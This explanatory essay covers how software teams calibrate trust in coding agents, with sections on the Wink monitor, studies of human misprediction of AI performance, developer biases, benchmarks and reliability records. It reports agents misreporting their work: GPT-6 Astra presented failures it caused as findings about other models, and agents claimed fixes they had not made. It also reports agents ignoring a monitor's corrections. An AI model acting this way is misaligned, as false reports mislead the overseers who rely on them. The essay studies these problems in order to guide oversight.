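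Agents recovered in 90.9% of cases where Wink intervened once and 79.1% of cases where it intervened several times. These figures make Wink look more effective than it was. Recovery meant that the same misbehaviour stopped and the agent made progress over the next 15 steps, not that it finished the task correctly. The single-intervention rate is also inflated because agents that failed to recover would tend to trigger another intervention and so leave that group. Some agents would have recovered without Wink. Nanda and colleagues noticed cases in which the agent had already corrected itself when the advice arrived.

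Comparisons with a control group avoid these problems and show much smaller effects. In one, Wink found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only monitored and 15.1% when it also intervened. In a 15-day trial that split users into two groups, Wink reduced failed tool calls by 4.2%, the amount of text the models processed by 5.3% and engineers' interventions by 4.2%. These reductions could be valuable at Meta's scale, but engineers still had to step in almost as often as they did without Wink. Nanda and colleagues did not report whether the resulting code had fewer bugs.

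In 37% of the failed recoveries examined by hand, the agent ignored Wink's correction, which was the most common reason for failure. The advice is only more text in the agent's input, so the agent can ignore it like any other instruction. Wink also acts only on the kinds of misbehaviour it was built to recognise, so it would miss an agent that confidently repairs the wrong function but follows every instruction and never repeats itself.

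## Calibrating trust in agents

Teams can't check everything an agent produces, so they have to choose which work to review closely. To choose well, they need to know where the agent is likely to fail. People learn this about colleagues by working with them for months, but the instincts they develop can mislead them about an agent.

### Average trust and trust in particular tasks

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its actual reliability, case by case. In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) distinguish the overall match between trust and capability from "resolution", which is how well a person, in deciding how much to trust a system, distinguishes what it does well from what it does badly.

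Suppose that an agent working on the calendar library succeeds on 98% of documentation tasks and 66% of changes to time zone code, and that three quarters of its tasks are documentation and the rest are time zone changes. Its overall success rate is 90%. A developer who expects 90% on every task will check too much of the documentation and too little of the time zone code.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and one can be high while the other is low. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts but seldom turned to them, partly for fear of being judged. They trusted AI less but used it more, because it was always available and they could ask anonymously. The sample was only eight students, but the result is a reason to judge developers' reliance on an agent by what they check rather than by a survey about trust.

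### Predicting an agent from what people find hard

A manager who sees a new programmer struggle with a simple loop will not assign her the payment system, because people who fail easy tasks usually fail hard ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested in *Human Learning about AI Performance* whether people reason about AI the same way and whether they are right to.

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 questions from an international mathematics test for school pupils. People recruited online answered 67% correctly, and ChatGPT answered 82% correctly. A question's difficulty for people had no measurable relation to whether ChatGPT got it right. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 other people to predict ChatGPT's performance on these questions and 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's.

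On average, people expected ChatGPT to answer 80% of the questions correctly, which was almost exactly its actual score. But they expected it to do better on questions that people find easy and worse on those that people find hard, so they were overconfident about the easy ones and underconfident about the hard ones. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was at about the right level but had almost no resolution, because their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's performance across questions, compared with 39% for predictions about people.

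People also updated their expectations of ChatGPT after a single example much as they would for a human, lowering their predictions more when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted that GPT-4o's choices would be much closer to human choices than they were.

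Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same habit across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They trained a small model on 18,972 such responses to predict when people change their minds. They then used it to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared those expectations with the models' actual answers.

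The measure they used depends on how costly a mistake is:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues averaged this over many questions and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, at 0.569, and the weakest model, Alpaca, matched them worst, at 0.466. With wrong answers weighted 99 times as heavily, which suits someone who will use a model only if 99% sure of it, the order reversed. GPT-4 came last at 0.379 and Alpaca first at 0.392.

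That second gap is small and comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so chance may have affected the order. The mechanism is still plausible. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it succeed at multivariable calculus may ask it all three kinds of question. If she asks equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong. The first model's user asks only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

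Neither experiment involved programming, where how hard a task is for people is probably a better guide. For example, the agents that Nashid and colleagues tested did worse on bugs that needed more varied edits in more scattered places, and such bugs are presumably harder for people too. The experiments show only that a developer's sense of difficulty may be much less reliable for an agent than for a colleague.

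### What happens if a team checks only the hard tasks

In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 tasks, of which 80 are easy for people and 20 are hard. A programmer fails 1% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. An agent fails 5% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones. The team has time to check the 20 hard tasks, and a check finds every failure.

| Author | Failures on 80 easy tasks | Failures on 20 hard tasks | Total | Share caught by checking the hard tasks |
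|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 | 88% |
| Agent | 4 | 3 | 7 | 43% |

The agent needs more checking than the programmer, but comparing only the averages hides this because the totals are nearly equal. With the same 20 checks, the team would miss 0.8 failures by the programmer and four by the agent. To catch 88% of the agent's failures, the team would have to check about 84 tasks.

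It is still right to check the hard tasks first, since a check on a hard task is three times as likely to find a failure as a check on an easy one. But it is a mistake to leave the other tasks unchecked because they look safe.

### Whether agents still fail at easy tasks

The ChatGPT and GPT-4 models in these experiments are several generations old, and AI no longer fails at some of the tasks best known for being easy for people but hard for AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that players must explore and work out. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and had in effect reached human level.

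Agents still fail in odd ways on everyday work. Epoch AI grades models on tasks that its own staff do, using the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow, while a staff designer made a simple one.

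In these tasks, models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples or making judgments. Their performance was more closely related to how clearly someone could define the work than to how hard it was. A person might well find matching a house style easier than writing the analysis. This suggests that programming teams should be wary of large jobs and also of small ones with unwritten requirements, such as making a new settings page look like the others.

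The tasks that agents can do reliably also change over time. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. A developer who decides what to check based on a failure from several months ago may therefore be checking the wrong things.

### How developers use suggestions

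Zhou and colleagues watched their 14 developers carry out 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a language model, mostly through a chat window. They linked 456 of the 808 (56.4%) to at least one cognitive bias, compared with about 44% of the other actions. (The abstract gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model, but that share is 46%.)

Two biases were especially common when developers used a model. Zhou and colleagues found "instant gratification", taking a quick result over a sound one, in 156 actions. They found "suggester preference", accepting a suggestion because it comes from an automated system, in 102. One developer building a web dashboard didn't want to deal with HTML, so he asked ChatGPT for a complete solution in Python and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he pasted in code from another AI tool, also without reading it, and after seven minutes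 he had a version that ran without errors.

Developers also trusted the models too little. One got a faulty answer from ChatGPT early in a debugging session, and when it later gave him the right answer, he dismissed it as the same thing again. A general warning to trust AI less would have hurt him, though it would have helped the developer who trusted the model too much.

The harm from these biases is harder to measure. Developers later reversed 29.8% of the biased actions that involved a model, compared with 29.5% of all actions that involved one. They reversed only about 22% of the actions that showed suggester preference. Perhaps the suggestions were mostly good, so accepting them without much thought did little harm. But the sessions lasted an hour, and developers would not have reversed bugs they didn't notice in that time.

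Half of the developers gave the model mentally demanding tasks, such as reading documentation or debugging, while the other half gave it repetitive tasks and kept the demanding ones for themselves. Both groups sorted tasks by how much effort they would take a person, which is a poor basis if the model's failures follow a different pattern.

### When bad help is worse than little help

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) measured how a wrong suggestion affects the person who receives it. They asked 95 graduate students, professional engineers and workers from an online marketplace to fix five real bugs in Java programs. For each bug, participants got a good machine-generated patch, a poor one, or only the name of the faulty method. The patches came from repair programs that predate language models, and all passed the available tests. The researchers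 classed them as good or poor based on earlier ratings by developers and students.

People who saw a good patch fixed the bug correctly 71% of the time, compared with 48% for those who knew only where the bug was and 33% for those who saw a poor patch. The benefit of good patches was clear, and it was largest for the hardest bug, which 70% of people with the good patch fixed and nobody else did. The apparent harm from poor patches could be due to chance (p = 0.09 after accounting for differences between bugs and people). Because the comparison group knew where the bug was, the experiment doesn't show how poor patches compare with no help.

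People could tell good patches from poor ones to some extent. They rated the good ones as much more helpful, and the instructions had warned them that a patch might not work. Yet the poor patches still seem to have misled some of them. Someone who recognises in general that a suggestion is weak may still look for the problem where it points.

Programmers can get stuck on bad advice even when they have a reliable way to check it. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave programmers nine faulty programs and a tool that tries to prove mathematically that a fix is correct. Ten people could consult GPT-4o mini and 15 could not use AI. The median number of tasks solved was lower in the group with AI, and nobody in that group solved the hardest task. In some sessions, the programmer repeatedly asked the model for a fix, received a plausible one,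 and found that the proof failed. The study is weak evidence about current agents' skill because the group was small and the model was weak even for 2025. It does show that a reliable check can catch wrong fixes without stopping people from going back to the same source for more.

Experience seemed to matter, although the sample was tiny. Novices did better with the model than without it, while experienced programmers did worse with it. Experienced programmers also sent it fewer messages, an average of 4.9 compared with 25 for novices.

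Developers may not notice when AI tools slow them down. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a randomly chosen half or so. They expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had cut it by about 20%, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer. In early 2026 METR reported that a follow-up suggested a real speed-up, but it considered the new estimate unreliable because many developers were no longer willing to do some of their tasks without AI. The tools have changed, so the slowdown is out of date. The gap between perceived and measured speed is the more lasting result, and a team that judges an agent's reliability only by impression could be just as wrong.

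### What benchmark scores leave out

Benchmark scores don't reliably prevent these misjudgments, because they average over tasks that other people chose. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. Astra led overall with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A team that used the overall index to choose a model for coding would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

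In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on their benchmark, which covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. Yet they call the model bad at software engineering.

Models that lead benchmarks can fall short on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how six models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's benchmark index.

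In an earlier round of tests in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of that standard on average. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as nearly two thirds of the way to automation. The points a model earns may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. The tasks also come from a single research group and only some involve programming, so another team's results could differ considerably.

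### Whether stated confidence helps

An agent could save a team a great deal of effort by saying which of its patches were doubtful, but only if its confidence varied with its success. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks and attaches "80% confident" to every patch. It is right on average, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which patches to open first. Suppose a second agent attaches 95% to half of its patches and 85% to the rest, and succeeds on 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. It is overconfident about both groups, but its numbers are far more useful because the second group contains three times as many failures. A team can correct this overconfidence by comparing past numbers with results, but the same comparison can't show which of the first agent's patches are more likely to fail.

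There seems to be no good evidence yet on how well coding agents' numerical confidence performs on this test. Their reports of success are a partial substitute, but the experiment by Zeng and colleagues showed that the reliability of those reports depends heavily on the model. A team therefore has to learn how reliable its own agent's reports are.

Until then, confident wording is more likely to mislead than to help. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites earlier research in which fluent explanations and expressed confidence affected people's trust whether or not the answer was correct. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on an AI's answers, and their bets tended to grow over time but fell after the AI was confidently wrong. People need quick, clear feedback to learn this way, but a developer may not discover for weeks that a patch was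 faulty, and by then she has probably forgotten how sure the agent sounded.

Trust in an agent is sturdier when it comes from checking the agent's work than from its tone. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), two students said they trusted ChatGPT because they could verify its suggestions with Dafny, a programming language that can prove whether code meets its specification. Their trust therefore rested on Dafny's checks rather than on ChatGPT itself.

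### Whether humanlike language misleads

Agents write "I've fixed the bug" and apologise when they haven't, which may encourage people to expect them to have the same strengths and weaknesses as a human colleague. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research that links humanlike features in machines to greater trust, and suggest that these features could also make people worse at predicting how the machines will perform. They didn't test this, since everyone in their experiment who assessed an AI assessed ChatGPT.

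Zhou and colleagues classed 14 of the actions involving a model as "humanization", and some of these were only a "please" or a "thank you". More than half of the developers they surveyed thought such behaviour made no difference, which is reasonable for politeness. The harmful cases involved a false belief about what information the model had. One developer asked for an edit button without mentioning spacing because he assumed ChatGPT would know his preferences from earlier conversations. Another said Copilot "just knows" what he wants to type, although its suggestion at that moment was wrong.

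An agent's most misleading words are probably those that imply memory or understanding. If an agent writes "I'll remember that", a developer may reasonably stop repeating the instruction, as she would with a colleague. That is safe only if the software saves the instruction for the next session, and the agent's statement is not evidence that it does.

### Estimating reliability from a team's own records

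A team that has used an agent for a few months and tracked the results properly has better evidence about its own work than any benchmark can provide. Epoch's evaluation is a useful model. Epoch sorts work into types, grades each piece by the standard a person would have to meet, and hands a type of task to an agent only when the results are good enough.

The team should choose the task types before looking at the results, or it will be tempted to define them to fit the failures. Types such as "documentation", "bug with a script that reproduces it" and "change to how a page looks" are better than "easy" and "hard", which depend on what humans find difficult. The team also has to decide what counts as a failure. A patch that needed repair a month later should count as a failure of the original task.

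Next, the team picks finished tasks of each type at random and examines them far more thoroughly than usual. Examining only suspicious patches would teach the team nothing about the ones that seemed fine. Ordinary review is not thorough enough, because if reviewers miss half of the faults, a recorded failure rate of 10% means a true rate of about 20%.

The calendar library's team might end up with a record like this one, which is again hypothetical. The last column shows the range of true failure rates that fit the results reasonably well (a 95% confidence interval).

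| Type of task | Tasks examined | Failures | Failure rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Bug with a script that reproduces it | 60 | 6 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Change to how a page looks | 30 | 6 | 20% | 9% to 37% |

Forty documentation tasks without a failure are encouraging, but the failure rate could still be as high as one in 12. The agent has failed at page changes twice as often as at bug fixes, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that more data could reverse the order. A small team will therefore do better with three or four broad task types than with 20 narrow ones.

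The failure rate alone doesn't settle how much to check, because some failures cost more than others. A check is worth making when

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance of a failure, c is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss if nobody does, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose that a review takes 20 minutes and catches half of the failures, and that the agent fails 5% of the time. If a mistake in the documentation costs half an hour to put right, the review saves less than one minute on average. If a faulty change to the database costs two working days, the same review saves 24 minutes and is worth making. For actions that could destroy data for good, L is so large that the team should rely on restricted access and backups, whatever the record shows.

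The record also covers only the kinds of work the team has given the agent. If developers have kept all the time zone code for themselves, a good record elsewhere is weak evidence that the agent can handle it. They can test this with little effort by giving the agent a few time zone bugs they have already fixed and comparing its fixes with their own, as long as the agent can't see the original fixes.

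An agent's track record becomes a less reliable guide when its model changes, and vendors release new models every few months. The team could keep 30 or so past tasks of various types, with tests that the agent never sees, and run each new version on them before relaxing or tightening its checks. The team should run each task several times, because a single success may be luck. If the new version fails on a type of task that the old one handled well, the team should resume close review of that type, even if the new model has a high benchmark score.
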